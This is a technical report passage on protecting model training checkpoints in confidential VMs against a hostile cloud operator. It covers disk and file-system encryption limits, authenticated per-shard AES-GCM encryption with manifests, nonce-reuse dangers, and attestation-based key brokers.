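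The maintainers of cryptsetup, the tool that opens LUKS disks, released a partial fix on October 19. A LUKS header specifies one cipher for the wrapped key and another for the data. Since version 2.8.1, cryptsetup has rejected the null cipher for the wrapped key when the disk has a password. It still accepts the null cipher for the data, which the maintainers consider important for backward compatibility. They also told Trail of Bits that LUKS isn't intended to provide integrity in this setting, so each confidential system has to check the header itself.

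The CVM should first copy the header into protected memory and then open the disk with that copy. Otherwise the operator could replace the header after the check. Trail of Bits describes three ways to do the check:

- **A message authentication code (MAC) over the header.** This is a tag computed with a secret key, and it exposes any change. Trail of Bits recommends it where possible, and Flashbots and Fortanix adopted it.
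- **Strict validation.** The CVM compares every relevant setting with a short list of allowed values, such as a single wrapped key and AES-XTS throughout. This also works for existing disks that have no MAC. Edgeless Systems, Oasis, Dstack, Cosmian and Secret Network chose it.
- **Measurement of the header.** The CVM leaves out the random salts and digests and includes the rest of the header in its attestation. A key broker can then refuse to release a key to a CVM whose disk has unsafe settings.

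The Confidential Containers team said the affected code was not in production use, and Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. Trail of Bits advised anyone who verifies attestations to reject the unpatched versions, since an operator might otherwise start one.

Red Hat describes a related attack that a strong cipher doesn't prevent, in which the attacker prepares an encrypted disk before the CVM first starts and keeps a copy of the disk's key. As a defense, Red Hat suggests signed evidence that the key came from a CVM at a stage of startup when nobody, including the owner, could intervene. For scratch space, it is easier to avoid both attacks by having the CVM generate a new random key at every start and set up the disk again with settings from its attested software, so that it never relies on an old header.

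### Lustre: encryption in the client

Disk encryption suits a drive that belongs to one machine, but the 1,024 hosts in the example share their checkpoint files. Buisson (2018), a Lustre developer, noted in a talk on putting encryption on top of Lustre that dm-crypt limits the space to the size of the block device and needs protection against a corrupted LUKS header. He also tested an encrypted ext4 file system inside a single large Lustre file. This setup doesn't solve the sharing problem, because two hosts can't safely write to an ordinary ext4 file system at the same time.

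Lustre now supports encryption in its client, which runs on each host and would run inside the CVM. It builds on fscrypt, a Linux kernel library for encrypting files and directories. The owner gives the client a master key and marks an empty directory as encrypted. For each new file in that directory, the client generates a random 16-byte nonce and stores it in the file's encryption context, an extended attribute (a small labeled record attached to the file). It derives the file's key from the master key and the nonce with a one-way function, so someone who obtains one file's key can't use it to recover the master key.

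The client then encrypts the contents with AES-256-XTS, one memory page (usually 4,096 bytes) at a time, using the block's number in the file in place of the sector number. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2019) shows the client encrypting each page into a temporary page before sending it, and decrypting the pages of a reply in place. The servers store the ciphertext as it arrives. The keys never go to the servers, according to Buisson's design documents, which Simmons published in *lustre* (2020), a series of patches to the file system. An attacker who can read all of a server's memory therefore still can't read the files.

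Lustre has also encrypted file names since version 2.15, but files created under version 2.14 keep their readable names after an upgrade. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) reports that sizes, permissions, timestamps and extended attributes remain unencrypted. With the usual name cipher, names in the same directory that share at least their first 16 characters have ciphertexts with the same beginning. Checkpoint shards often have long names that differ only at the end, so the operator could tell which files belong together.

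Lustre's client encryption does not authenticate file contents. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* explains that the library supports no authenticated modes because ciphertext longer than the plaintext is difficult to handle. As a result, according to Buisson's 2023 talk *Lustre Client Encryption*, if someone without the key writes a single byte to an encrypted file, the client reads garbage.

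The scheme therefore has most of the weaknesses of dm-crypt without tags. It hides repeated data better because every new file gets a new key, so the operator can compare versions only if the run overwrites a file in place. But the operator could apparently swap shards, because a file's key depends on the master key and a nonce stored with the file. If the operator exchanged two shards along with their encryption contexts, the client would decrypt both correctly and load them in the wrong places.

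The setting that turns encryption on is also stored on the servers, as an attribute of the directory. The design documents warn that an attacker could disable or weaken encryption in a directory where programs will later write sensitive data, which is much the same danger as in the LUKS2 case. The client provides limited protection by blocking the mixing of encrypted and unencrypted files in an encrypted directory, and the documents recommend checking the settings of the top-level directories before use. In a training run, a check at startup may not be enough, because the operator controls the servers for weeks afterward.

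Client encryption also makes backups harder. The kernel library blocks access to the raw ciphertext without the key, so ordinary tools can't copy an encrypted file without it. In 2023 Buisson was still developing a workaround for Lustre. An owner who wants to keep a second copy with another operator would have to make it from inside a CVM that has the key.

### IBM Storage Scale

The Storage Scale client encrypts files in a similar way. Each file has its own key, which the client wraps under a master key and stores in an extended attribute. A host obtains the master key from a separate key manager by presenting a certificate. Gerrard and colleagues note that a file can require several master keys at once, so two parties could share control of a checkpoint.

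The contents cross the network as ciphertext (IBM, 2020). Gerrard and colleagues suggest in their introduction that server-side encryption may be better against eavesdropping, but they conclude the opposite in their detailed comparison. File names, access times and other attributes stay readable, so the operator could tell what a file is from a name like "step-120000-optimizer-shard-17".

Storage Scale does not appear to authenticate contents either. The ciphers that IBM (2019) listed for release 5.0.3 all use AES in XTS or CBC mode, and neither mode produces an authentication tag. An older version of IBM's documentation, *Encryption*, says that encryption can protect against stolen disks and unprivileged users but not against malicious acts by a cluster administrator.

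One reason for this is probably that when a program creates a file, policy rules decide whether the client encrypts it. An administrator who can change the rules could make the next checkpoint plaintext. The client also keeps decrypted file data in memory. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* explains that by default the client does not copy this data to a local cache drive, because an attacker could remove the drive and read it, but an administrator can change that default. A confidential run that uses Storage Scale would have to lock both settings in the attested software, and it may be unable to lock the policy rules if the operator's cluster owns the file system.

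### Encryption in the training program

A training program that encrypts its own checkpoints can easily use authenticated encryption, because its files can be slightly longer than the plaintext, which leaves space for authentication tags. The tags can also cover the step and shard number, so a swapped shard fails the check. No storage setting can turn the encryption off.

Encryption above the disk layer can also take advantage of how a program uses its data. Sommer and colleagues argue that general disk encryption does unnecessary work because it has to allow for a change to any sector at any time. For files that are written once and then only read, such as checkpoints, their system, CVM-Store, computes a tree of hashes once, and the top hash authenticates the whole file. CVM-Store is built for AMD CVMs with local solid-state drives, and it overlaps encryption with transfers to and from the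 drive. For large objects, they report write speeds within about 1% of the unprotected drive. These results show that encryption above the disk layer can be fast on one machine, but they don't cover a parallel file system with a thousand writers.

A checkpoint encrypted by the application is an ordinary file, so the operator's tools can back it up or move it without the key, and the owner can keep a copy in another company's storage. The key can also stay within one program. With Lustre or dm-crypt encryption, anyone with root access in the CVM can read the files in plaintext, and in many clusters that includes the Kubernetes administrator. Encrypting in the application keeps plaintext out of the file system, but root users can often read a program's memory too, so the owner still has to lock down the CVM.

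The main objection to encrypting in the application is that programmers make mistakes. Sommer and colleagues call this approach error-prone and often incomplete. It protects only the files that someone remembered to include, and a library might write a temporary file, or the kernel might move part of the program's memory to a swap file. It makes sense to encrypt the host's local drive with dm-crypt as well, so that this data doesn't reach the operator as plaintext.

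Owners who can't change their training code, for example because a supplier wrote it, may still be able to use authenticated encryption, since large runs already save in two stages. The unchanged code can write its 13.7 GB share to a file system held in the CVM's memory, and a separate program in the same CVM can encrypt the files and copy them to shared storage. To restart, that program fetches the files, checks them and puts them where the training code expects them. This is a design suggestion, and nobody appears to have published measurements of it at this scale.

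| Data | Where to encrypt | The case for it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoints | Training program | Detects changes and swapped shards, works on any storage | Sizes, timing, replay of complete old checkpoints |
| Scratch space on a host's own drive | dm-crypt with a new random key at each start, and dm-integrity if the host can afford slower writes | Covers temporary files and swap without code changes | Replay during the run. The data is lost at a restart, so local checkpoint copies need the training program's encryption |
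| Checkpoints from existing code that can write to local memory | Separate draining program in the CVM | Adds authenticated encryption without changing the training code | The same as for shared checkpoints |
| Checkpoints from existing code that must write straight to shared storage | Lustre or Storage Scale client | Hides contents from the storage servers | Metadata, undetected corruption, replay, settings that the operator may be able to change |
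| Any of these, on storage that the operator already encrypts | Leave the server's encryption on as an extra layer | Protects metadata on stolen or discarded drives | Everything the operator could see without it |

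## Writing an encrypted checkpoint from thousands of processes

A large run has one training process per GPU, so in the example 8,192 processes write each checkpoint together. Each process holds about 1.7 GB of the state and writes it as one shard. Any process can fail halfway through its write, and the operator can rearrange the files afterward, so whoever loads the checkpoint must be able to verify that it is complete and unaltered.

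Nobody appears to have published a system that does this for a confidential run on GPUs, but most of the parts exist. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpointing software that ByteDance uses in production but doesn't discuss encryption. Several released tools encrypt finished models. The design below combines ideas from both with the official rules for AES-GCM.

### The procedure

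Each process copies its share of the state into the CVM's private memory, and the GPUs then resume training. The process splits the copy into 1 MiB pieces, compresses each piece, and then encrypts and authenticates it as a chunk. It writes the chunks to shared storage and reports to a lead process once the storage has confirmed them. After receiving all 8,192 reports, the lead process commits the checkpoint by writing its manifest.

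```
save(step):
    # lead process
    ckpt_key = 32 random bytes              # new for every attempt
    for each shard s:
        send HKDF(ckpt_key, s) to the process that writes s

    # every process
    state = copy of this process's share
    for i, piece in enumerate(split(state, 1 MiB)):
        ad = (format, run, step, shard, i)  # associated data
        write AES_GCM(shard_key, nonce=i, compress(piece), ad)
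    wait until storage confirms the shard
    report (shard, number of chunks, hash of all tags)

    # lead process, once every process has reported
    manifest = layout of the tensors + all reports
    write wrap(run_key, ckpt_key) and the encrypted manifest
```

HKDF is a standard function that derives many keys from one, and someone with a derived key can't recover the original. The processes exchange keys and reports over encrypted connections between their CVMs.

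If any process fails before the commit, the lead process abandons the attempt and starts again with a new checkpoint key. A process whose upload fails should resend the ciphertext it already has. If the buffer has changed since then, encrypting it again would use the same key and nonce for two different plaintexts.

### Why the manifest comes last

A restarting run looks for manifests and ignores any shard that no manifest lists. If the run crashes during a save, the unfinished files are therefore harmless, and it restarts from the previous checkpoint. The lead process writes the manifest last because, if it wrote the manifest first, a crash could leave a list of shards that don't exist. The run should keep the previous checkpoint until the new manifest is in storage.

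Against a hostile operator, the manifest works together with the chunk encryption:

| What the operator does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Deletes a shard | The manifest lists it |
| Cuts off the end of a shard | The manifest gives the number of chunks |
| Reorders the chunks in a shard | Each chunk's tag depends on its number |
| Swaps two shards | Each shard has its own key |
| Mixes in a shard from an earlier checkpoint | Each checkpoint has its own key |
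| Presents an unfinished checkpoint | It has no manifest |
| Restores a complete old checkpoint with its manifest | Nothing in the checkpoint itself |

Mixed shards are the most dangerous of these because a model that combines layers from two training steps might load and run without an error. Defending against the last attack requires separate proof of which manifest is the latest.

Waiting for thousands of processes to finish can be slow. Wan and colleagues found that the standard PyTorch function for this stalled training for about 20 seconds per save at around 10,000 GPUs. They replaced it with messages passed up a tree of machines and ran the check in the background. The same messages can signal when to write the manifest.

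Planning which process saves what also adds delay. It took 62 seconds for a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs. ByteCheckpoint plans once per session and then reuses the plan and the metadata file. An encrypted run can reuse the layout too, but the hashes change with every save, so the lead process has to collect them each time. With one 32-byte hash per shard, it collects about 260 KB. If the manifest listed the tag of every chunk instead, it would collect 214 MB.

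### What a repeated nonce gives away

NIST Special Publication 800-38D (2007) specifies AES-GCM. Besides the key, nonce and plaintext, AES-GCM takes associated data, which it authenticates but doesn't encrypt. Encryption produces an authentication tag of up to 16 bytes, and the reader must supply the same associated data when decrypting, or the tag check fails.

From the key and nonce, AES-GCM generates a keystream S, a string of random-looking bits as long as the plaintext P. It combines them with XOR (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. If a program uses the same key and nonce twice, the keystream is the same both times, and an attacker can cancel it by combining the two ciphertexts:

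C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The XOR of two checkpoints of the same model shows roughly which weights moved and how far, because most weights change only slightly between saves and their leading bits cancel out. An attacker who knows one checkpoint can recover the other completely, and in a fine-tuning run the first checkpoint may consist of public weights. Adam's averages start at zero, so a checkpoint from before the first training step contains 8 TB of zeros, whose ciphertext is the keystream itself.

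The tags fail as well. AES-GCM computes each tag from the ciphertext C and the associated data A:

T = GHASH(H, A, C) ⊕ M

H is a secret number that depends only on the key, and the mask M depends on the key and the nonce. GHASH uses A and C as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at H. When a nonce repeats, the two masks are equal and cancel out, which leaves an equation with H as the only unknown. NIST warns that an attacker can then probably find H and make valid tags for other ciphertexts.

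Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so the operator could reverse the sign of any weight it chose. If it knows the original values, it could replace them with its own. This is worse than tampering with data under AES-XTS disk encryption, where changes to the ciphertext only produce random values. NIST considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

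### Why every restart needs a new key

The simplest way to avoid repeating a nonce is to use a counter. Suppose the whole run uses one key, and each process builds its nonces from its own number and a counter that goes up with every chunk. A shard has about 1,630 chunks, so after 100 checkpoints the counter has reached about 163,000. If the host then fails and the replacement process starts counting from zero, its next save reuses the first checkpoint's nonces, and the operator may still have that checkpoint's ciphertext.

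Saving the counter in the checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. If the host fails while a process is writing checkpoint 101, the process restores the counter from checkpoint 100 and reuses the nonces from checkpoint 101. The new plaintext probably differs from the old one, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order and engineers may have changed a setting before restarting. Nonces based on the step number have the same flaw. The operator can also force nonce reuse by resetting a host during a save.

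NIST requires that a loss of power not lead to repeated nonces. It suggests keeping in permanent storage a counter value that is always ahead of the one in use, or refusing to encrypt until there is a new key. A CVM's permanent storage normally belongs to the operator, who could put back an old counter value. The run therefore needs a new key after a restart, and that key has to be random. If the run derived it from a restart number, the operator could roll back that number too.

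If each save attempt uses a new random key, restarts need no special handling. This also protects a run that the operator has secretly started twice from the same checkpoint, because the two copies choose different keys.

### How long one key lasts

Random nonces need no counter, but they can collide by chance. NIST requires the probability of a repeat over the life of a key to stay below 2⁻³², so it limits each key to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) encryptions with random 96-bit nonces.

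At 1 MiB per chunk, a 14 TB checkpoint takes about 13.4 million encryptions. One key can therefore encrypt 321 checkpoints. A run that saves every 10 minutes writes that many in 54 hours. If the hosts also encrypted logits under this key at the rate of ByteDance's large text job, the key would last only about five hours.

The limit is conservative. A 90-day run with a single key would exceed it by a factor of 40, and the probability of a repeat would still be only about one in 5 million. But switching to a new key takes almost no effort, so there is no good reason to take the risk.

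The 2³² limit doesn't apply to an implementation that uses only 96-bit nonces built from counters. For these, NIST suggests 32 bits to identify the device and 64 bits for the counter, which is ample for 8,192 processes. The main options compare as follows:

| Scheme | Use of the 2³² limit | At a restart | If a nonce repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run key, random nonces | Reached after 321 checkpoints | Nothing to recover | The attacker can forge chunks from the whole run |
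| One run key, counter nonces | No such limit | Every process must recover its counter | The same |
| New key per checkpoint, random nonces | 0.3% | New key | The attacker can forge chunks from one checkpoint |
| New key per shard and attempt, counter nonces | No such limit | New key | The attacker can forge chunks from one shard |
| Misuse-resistant mode | Depends on the mode | A repeat does limited harm | Mainly reveals whether two plaintexts are identical |

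The pseudocode uses the fourth scheme. It suits checkpoints because each process writes its shard once, from beginning to end, and the chunk number can serve as the nonce.

Misuse-resistant modes are designed for programs that can't guarantee unique nonces. AES-GCM-SIV, the best known, computes the tag from the plaintext first and uses it to generate the keystream, so different plaintexts get different keystreams even if the nonce repeats. Encryption therefore has to read the data twice. AES-GCM-SIV would be a sensible choice for an owner who doesn't trust the surrounding code to create new keys correctly.

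*Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)*, a draft by Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson (2026), proposes the smaller change of deriving a new H for every nonce. If a nonce repeats, this should confine forgery to that nonce, but the two plaintexts encrypted under it would still be exposed.

NIST is slowly changing the official rules. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops considered the 2³² limit a significant problem. It lists methods such as XAES-256-GCM that derive a new key from a longer nonce. NIST plans to handle repeated nonces with a separate kind of cipher, called an accordion mode, because a variant of GCM that tolerated them might be much slower.

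In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposes a wider version of GCM with 192-bit nonces and asks whether 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough. It also says the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. There was no draft text when the comment period closed in July 2026, so a run that starts now should follow the 2007 rules and use full 128-bit tags.

### From the run key to the chunk

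The design has three levels of keys:

- The run key encrypts only checkpoint keys. The key broker's policy determines which machines can obtain it.
- The checkpoint key is random and new for every attempt to save. The lead process wraps it under the run key and stores the result next to the manifest.
- Each shard key comes from the checkpoint key and the shard number, and encrypts about 1,630 chunks. The lead process derives one more key in the same way for the manifest.

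Only the lead process needs the run key during a save. An attacker who breaks into one of the other 1,023 hosts gets the keys to that host's eight shards, whose contents were already in its memory. If every host had the run key, a single break-in would expose every checkpoint the operator had kept.

Wrapping also makes it easier to change the run key, because the owner only has to re-encrypt a few short checkpoint keys. Changing the run key doesn't help after a leak, since the operator may have copies of the old wrapped keys. Wrapping also lets the owner give a test machine the key to one checkpoint without the run key. That machine could then forge shards as well as read them, because AES-GCM uses the same key for both. If forgery is a concern, the lead process can include a cryptographic hash of each shard's ciphertext in the manifest and sign it.

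The associated data for each chunk is the format version, run, step, shard number and chunk number. These fields aren't stored with the chunk because the reader rebuilds them from the manifest and the chunk's position. Since every shard has a new key, they are mostly backup protection, but they still catch some programming errors, such as accidentally using one key for two steps.

The shard number must identify the file, not the GPU that later reads it. Otherwise, a run that restarts on a different number of GPUs would rebuild the wrong associated data and reject a valid checkpoint.

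### Chunks that fit a different parallel layout

Runs often load a checkpoint under a different parallel layout, meaning a different division of the model among GPUs. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 layout changes when pretraining resumed, 13,080 when models moved to a new training stage, and 19,844 for tests.

ByteCheckpoint stores the description of the tensors, the model's arrays of numbers, separately from their contents. Each process writes the contents to its own files. One global metadata file lists each saved piece with its tensor's name, its position and size within the whole tensor, and the file and byte range that hold it.

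Suppose two GPUs each saved half of a matrix with 512 rows, and four GPUs now load it. The second of the four needs rows 128 to 255. The metadata file lists these rows as the second half of the first saved piece, so the GPU reads only those bytes. Training software often splits the optimizer state partway through a row, and ByteCheckpoint records such a piece as several rectangles. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this took 0.21 seconds, compared with 4.12 seconds for the usual method of reassembling the tensors first.

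In an encrypted checkpoint, this description belongs in the manifest, which also hides the names and shapes from the operator. The chunks must be small enough for a GPU to read part of a shard. A process could encrypt its whole 1.7 GB shard at once, since NIST allows up to about 64 GiB in one encryption, but a single tag would then cover the whole shard, and a GPU that needed a few rows would have to fetch and check all of it. With 1 MiB chunks, the GPU fetches only the chunks that overlap the range it needs, so it reads less than 1 MiB of unneeded data at each end.

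Very small chunks waste space because each one carries its own nonce and tag. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a confidential training design for Graphcore's processors. ITX uses frames of at most 1 KB because that is the largest read the connection to the host supports, and each frame includes a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag.

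| Unit of encryption | Nonce and tag | Added to a 14 TB checkpoint | Encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB frame, as in ITX | 32 bytes | 452 GB (about 3%) | 14.1 billion |
| 1 MiB chunk | 28 bytes | 374 MB (0.003%) | 13.4 million |
| Whole 1.7 GB shard | 28 bytes | 0.2 MB | 8,192 |

With 1 KB frames, a single checkpoint would require more than three times the 2³² encryptions allowed with random nonces. ITX avoids this limit by constructing its nonces from stream identifiers and frame numbers. With a counter nonce, a 1 MiB chunk needs only the 16-byte tag stored with it, since the reader already has the chunk number.

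### Compression before encryption

Compression works by finding patterns, and good ciphertext has none, so a process has to compress the data before encrypting it. The gain is modest because trained weights look almost random. NVIDIA reports that whole checkpoints shrink by a factor of 1.14 with Zstandard, a common general-purpose method, and 1.18 with gANS, a method built for GPUs.

The 2-byte weights compress best, by a factor of almost 1.5 with gANS, while the optimizer's 4-byte averages compress by a factor of only 1.06 to 1.10. NVIDIA's test checkpoints left out the precise 4-byte copy of the weights but included gradients, which also compress well. If the 4-byte copy compresses about as well as the averages, the example's checkpoint would shrink by a factor of about 1.12, saving 1.5 TB. The run could save 2 TB by leaving out the 2-byte weights, which it can usually recreate by rounding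 the 4-byte copy.

NVIDIA's sample code compresses the data on the GPU. Doing the same in a confidential run would send less data through the encrypted link to the CPU, although NVIDIA gives no results for confidential mode. The sample compresses each tensor as a whole, so reading part of a tensor requires decompressing all of it. A sharded checkpoint should instead compress each 1 MiB piece separately and record the compressed lengths. File sizes would then reveal a little about how compressible the contents are, but padding each shard to a round size would hide most of this.

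Encryption also prevents deduplication, in which a storage system saves space by keeping only one copy of identical blocks, because the same data encrypted under a new key becomes different ciphertext. The lost savings are largest for a fine-tuning run with most of its layers frozen, since each checkpoint contains the same frozen weights.

The training program can deduplicate shards itself by having the new manifest refer to an earlier shard and include that shard's key. The run must then keep the old shard as long as any manifest refers to it, and the operator can tell that part of the model hasn't changed.

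The alternative is to let the storage system recognize identical data, which reveals more to the operator. *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache* (Cao, 2026) describes such a leak in software that encrypts a language model's stored intermediate results. The file names contain a hash derived from the content, so someone who can list the files can tell when two customers have stored the same text.

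### Tools that encrypt tensors

The most mature tool is probably Tensorizer, a library from the cloud company CoreWeave for loading models quickly. CoreWeave's *tensorizer* (2026) lists version 2.12.1, from April 2026, as stable. The widely used inference program vLLM can load Tensorizer's files and supports their encryption (vLLM, *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*).

tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* explains that the library encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB with XSalsa20-Poly1305, another authenticated cipher. It stores the tags separately, so the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext and the library can encrypt it in place. The documentation gives a speed of 31 GiB/s on about 26 processor cores, far more than each host in the example needs.

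Tensorizer neither encrypts nor authenticates the names, shapes and types of the tensors, and it doesn't detect reordered or missing chunks. An operator could therefore rearrange parts of a weight matrix without causing an error. The documentation lists these limits and describes Tensorizer as providing a small amount of authentication, for purposes such as confirming that the reader has the right password.

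*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, the usual file format for published models, by encrypting each tensor with its own random key and wrapping that key under a master key. The header contains the wrapped keys, nonces and tags, along with the tensors' names and shapes, and adds only about 0.25 KB per tensor. Anyone can read the header, but a digital signature covers it, so a reader can detect a swapped or altered tensor. The released library supports AES-GCM and a similar cipher, ChaCha20-Poly1305.

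Saving an encrypted model took about 60% longer on average than saving an unencrypted one, mostly because of memory copying. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, the copy added 0.165 seconds and the encryption 0.046 seconds. Encrypted saving also increased peak memory use by about half. A checkpointing program can avoid the extra copy by encrypting the state in place after it leaves the GPU, as long as nothing else needs the plaintext.

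Zhu and colleagues designed the format for distributing finished models, and each signature covers only one file. The format has no manifest that ties thousands of files to one training step, so an operator could replace one shard with a correctly signed older version. A team could still build on the encryption code in either tool, but it would have to add the step and shard numbers, the manifest and the commit.

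## Releasing the checkpoint key to different attested hardware

A restarted run can't read its checkpoints until one of its machines has the run key. The key can't exist only in the CVMs' memory, because a power failure could wipe every copy at once. The owner also can't leave it unencrypted on the operator's disks. TEEs usually store a secret by sealing it, which means encrypting it so that only a specified machine or software state can recover it. But most sealing keys depend on a secret inside one processor, so if a host fails permanently, its replacement can't decrypt the run key.

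A large run therefore needs a key that outlives any single machine, and a rule for which new machines may have it.

### What sealing ties a secret to

Intel's SGX derives a sealing key from the processor's secret and the identity of the enclave, the protected process that requests the key. *I Can't Escape Myself* (Andrade, Silva and Correia) describes two ways to define that identity. One uses the enclave's exact measurement, so any change to the code produces a different key. The other uses the public key of the enclave's author, so an updated enclave from the same author can still open old data. With either method, the data can be unsealed only on the processor that sealed it.

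On AMD's SEV-SNP, a CVM can request a key from the processor and choose which values are used to derive it, such as the CVM's measurement or the firmware version. The derivation normally starts from a secret unique to the chip, so another machine can't derive the same key. Islet's *Sealing Key Derivation* documents a similar choice for Arm's confidential computing. Keys based on the developer's identity stay the same after a software update, while keys based on an exact measurement change.

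Intel's TDX originally had no sealing. Intel (2026) specifies an optional function, TDG.MR.KEY.GET, that gives a CVM a sealing key. The function is part of the TDX module, the software layer that separates CVMs from the host. The CVM chooses which measurements, settings and security versions the key depends on. Both this version and the one from September 2025 (Intel, 2025) tie the key to one platform, so a CVM that migrates gets a different key.

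Older machines may never support sealing. *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, part of the documentation for the confidential computing network Cocoon, lists it as a future feature of TDX 2.0. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, module versions 1.5 and 2.0 are for different platforms, so an owner probably can't add sealing by updating software alone. The CVM can query the module to check whether it supports sealing.

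A virtual TPM is a software version of the security chip found in most PCs. It can seal a secret to measurements taken during boot, so a new kernel usually makes the secret unavailable until someone seals it again. A virtual TPM can move to a new host if its stored state moves too. But if the host runs the virtual TPM, the operator can read its secrets. Running it inside a TEE prevents this, but its stored state then needs a key that remains available after a change of host, just as the checkpoint does.

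### Two workarounds

Andrade and colleagues designed Inter-Processor Attestation and Sealing (IPAS) to let an SGX enclave decrypt its data on another processor. The cloud provider keeps one machine permanently available and starts a second copy of the customer's enclave there. The two copies attest to each other, and the original sends its data key to the copy. The copy seals the key to its own processor and returns the sealed key, which the original stores with its data. After the original moves, it requests a new copy on the permanent machine. That copy unseals the key and sends it back.

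The customer has to trust only its own enclave code, because the cloud provider's service never has access to the key. Andrade and colleagues measured less than four seconds of processor time for the mutual attestation and less than four more to obtain the key, excluding network delays and Intel's attestation service. The scheme's weakness is that if the permanent machine's processor fails, every key sealed there is lost unless the customer has sealed copies elsewhere. IPAS was also built for SGX enclaves, whereas a GPU training run uses CVMs.

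The other workaround adds sealing to TDX by running an SGX enclave next to the CVM as a helper. In *Loose SEAL*, a design published on the forum of the company Flashbots, the CVM generates a key pair and sends the helper an attestation containing the public key. The helper checks that both run on the same machine, derives a key from its own sealing key and the CVM's measurements, and encrypts the result to the public key. Cocoon's version computes:

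persistent key = SHA256(SGX sealing key ‖ TDX measurements ‖ TDX firmware level ‖ SHA256(key name))

The symbol ‖ means the inputs are joined end to end. The CVM must also verify the helper's attestation, because the operator could otherwise substitute a false helper. Cocoon includes the firmware level, so a firmware update changes the key. *Loose SEAL* leaves it out, so the key stays the same after an update to the CVM's side of the platform. Neither design helps with a replacement host, and Cocoon warns that the key is lost forever if the CPU fails.

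| Method | Replacement processor | Firmware update | New software image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, exact measurement | Breaks | Survives an upgrade | Breaks |
| SGX, author's key | Breaks | Survives an upgrade | Survives if the author and product are the same |
| SEV-SNP derived key | Normally breaks | Depends on the CVM's choices | Depends on the CVM's choices |
| TDX sealing key | Breaks | Depends on the versions in the key request | Depends on the measurements in the key request |
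| Virtual TPM | Survives if its state moves too | Breaks if the firmware is among the sealed measurements | Usually breaks |
| IPAS | Survives while the permanent machine does | As for SGX | As for SGX |
| *Loose SEAL* | Breaks | Survives if only the CVM's side changes | Breaks |
| Cocoon | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

A host could still seal the run key to itself as a local backup and recover it after a restart without outside approval. But the owner couldn't revoke that copy or see when a machine used it, so the backup would undermine the controls described below.

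### How a key broker releases the run key

A key broker holds the run key outside the training machines and releases it only to CVMs that pass attestation. Andrade and colleagues considered such a trusted service but rejected it because the customer would have to run it or trust the cloud provider to run it. Running a small extra service is a minor burden for a company that rents 8,192 GPUs.

A release could work as follows:

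1. The new CVM starts from the owner's image and generates a key pair in private memory. The private key never leaves it.
2. The CVM contacts the broker, which returns a nonce, here a fresh random number that shows the evidence is new.
3. The CVM hashes its public key together with the nonce. It asks the CPU for an attestation report that includes this hash, and it sends the same hash to each GPU as the random number for that GPU's report.
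4. The CVM sends the broker its public key, the reports and the certificates needed to verify them.
5. The broker verifies every report and confirms that it contains the right hash. It then compares the measurements, firmware versions and security settings with its policy.
6. The broker records the decision in a log, encrypts the run key to the CVM's public key, and sends it.
7. The CVM decrypts the run key and uses it to unwrap the key of the checkpoint that it needs.

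The hash in the CPU's report prevents the operator from combining a valid attestation with the operator's own public key, because the hash would not match the replacement key. The broker should write the log entry before it sends anything, since a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave a release with no record.

A GPU's attestation report alone doesn't prove that the GPU belongs to this CVM, because a genuine GPU signs a report containing whatever number the software controlling it supplies. The broker has to rely on the measured driver in the CVM, which sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU, so a valid GPU report adds little protection if the CPU's report is false.

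### Key brokers in use

NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* documents most of this procedure. FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning, in which several organizations train a model without pooling their data. FLARE uses Trustee, a combined attestation service and key broker from the open-source project Confidential Containers.

FLARE checks the CPU and GPUs at different stages. A small program in the initial boot files contacts Trustee, which checks the CPU's evidence and releases the key to the CVM's encrypted disk. The training software then attests both the CPU and the GPUs, and can repeat the check while it runs. A training run could use the same order, but the broker should withhold the run key until the GPUs pass attestation.

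NVIDIA explains that on AMD systems the default measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware but omits the kernel, the initial boot files and the kernel's startup options. The launch setting `kernel-hashes=on` adds all three. If the owner recorded the expected measurement without this setting, the operator could replace the kernel without changing the measurement.

FLARE also stores application logs on disk unencrypted, where the operator can read them, and lets the operator edit a configuration directory before the CVM starts. An editable configuration may suit federated learning, where each site has its own settings. A confidential training run would need to put any setting that affects security in the measured image, or verify the owner's signature on it.

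The large cloud companies offer comparable services. Amazon's key management service can encrypt its reply with the public key in an enclave's attestation, Microsoft's Azure Key Vault can attach release rules to a key, and Google Cloud can give attested workloads access to its key service. These services are convenient if the owner trusts the cloud company with keys, but an owner who treats the company as a potential attacker should keep the run key elsewhere.

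### ITX: a key that needs everyone's consent

ITX, the research design for Graphcore's processors, resumes training without a central key broker. It is the most detailed published design found so far for resuming a confidential training run. It lets several parties train a model together without trusting one another. For example, a developer could supply the code and two hospitals could supply patient data.

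Graphcore's processor has 1,472 small cores, called tiles, each with its own memory. ITX adds a security chip to the board. This chip attests the processor and manages its keys. The compiler plans every data transfer in advance, and the hardware encrypts data on its way to the host, so the host's CPU doesn't need a TEE.

Vaswani and colleagues describe these steps for starting or resuming a job:

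1. The host gives the security chip a manifest describing the job, a public key from each party, and the number of the checkpoint to load, if any.
2. The chip clears the tiles' memory and creates a new key pair. It signs an attestation report that covers its public key, the manifest, the parties' identities and the checkpoint number.
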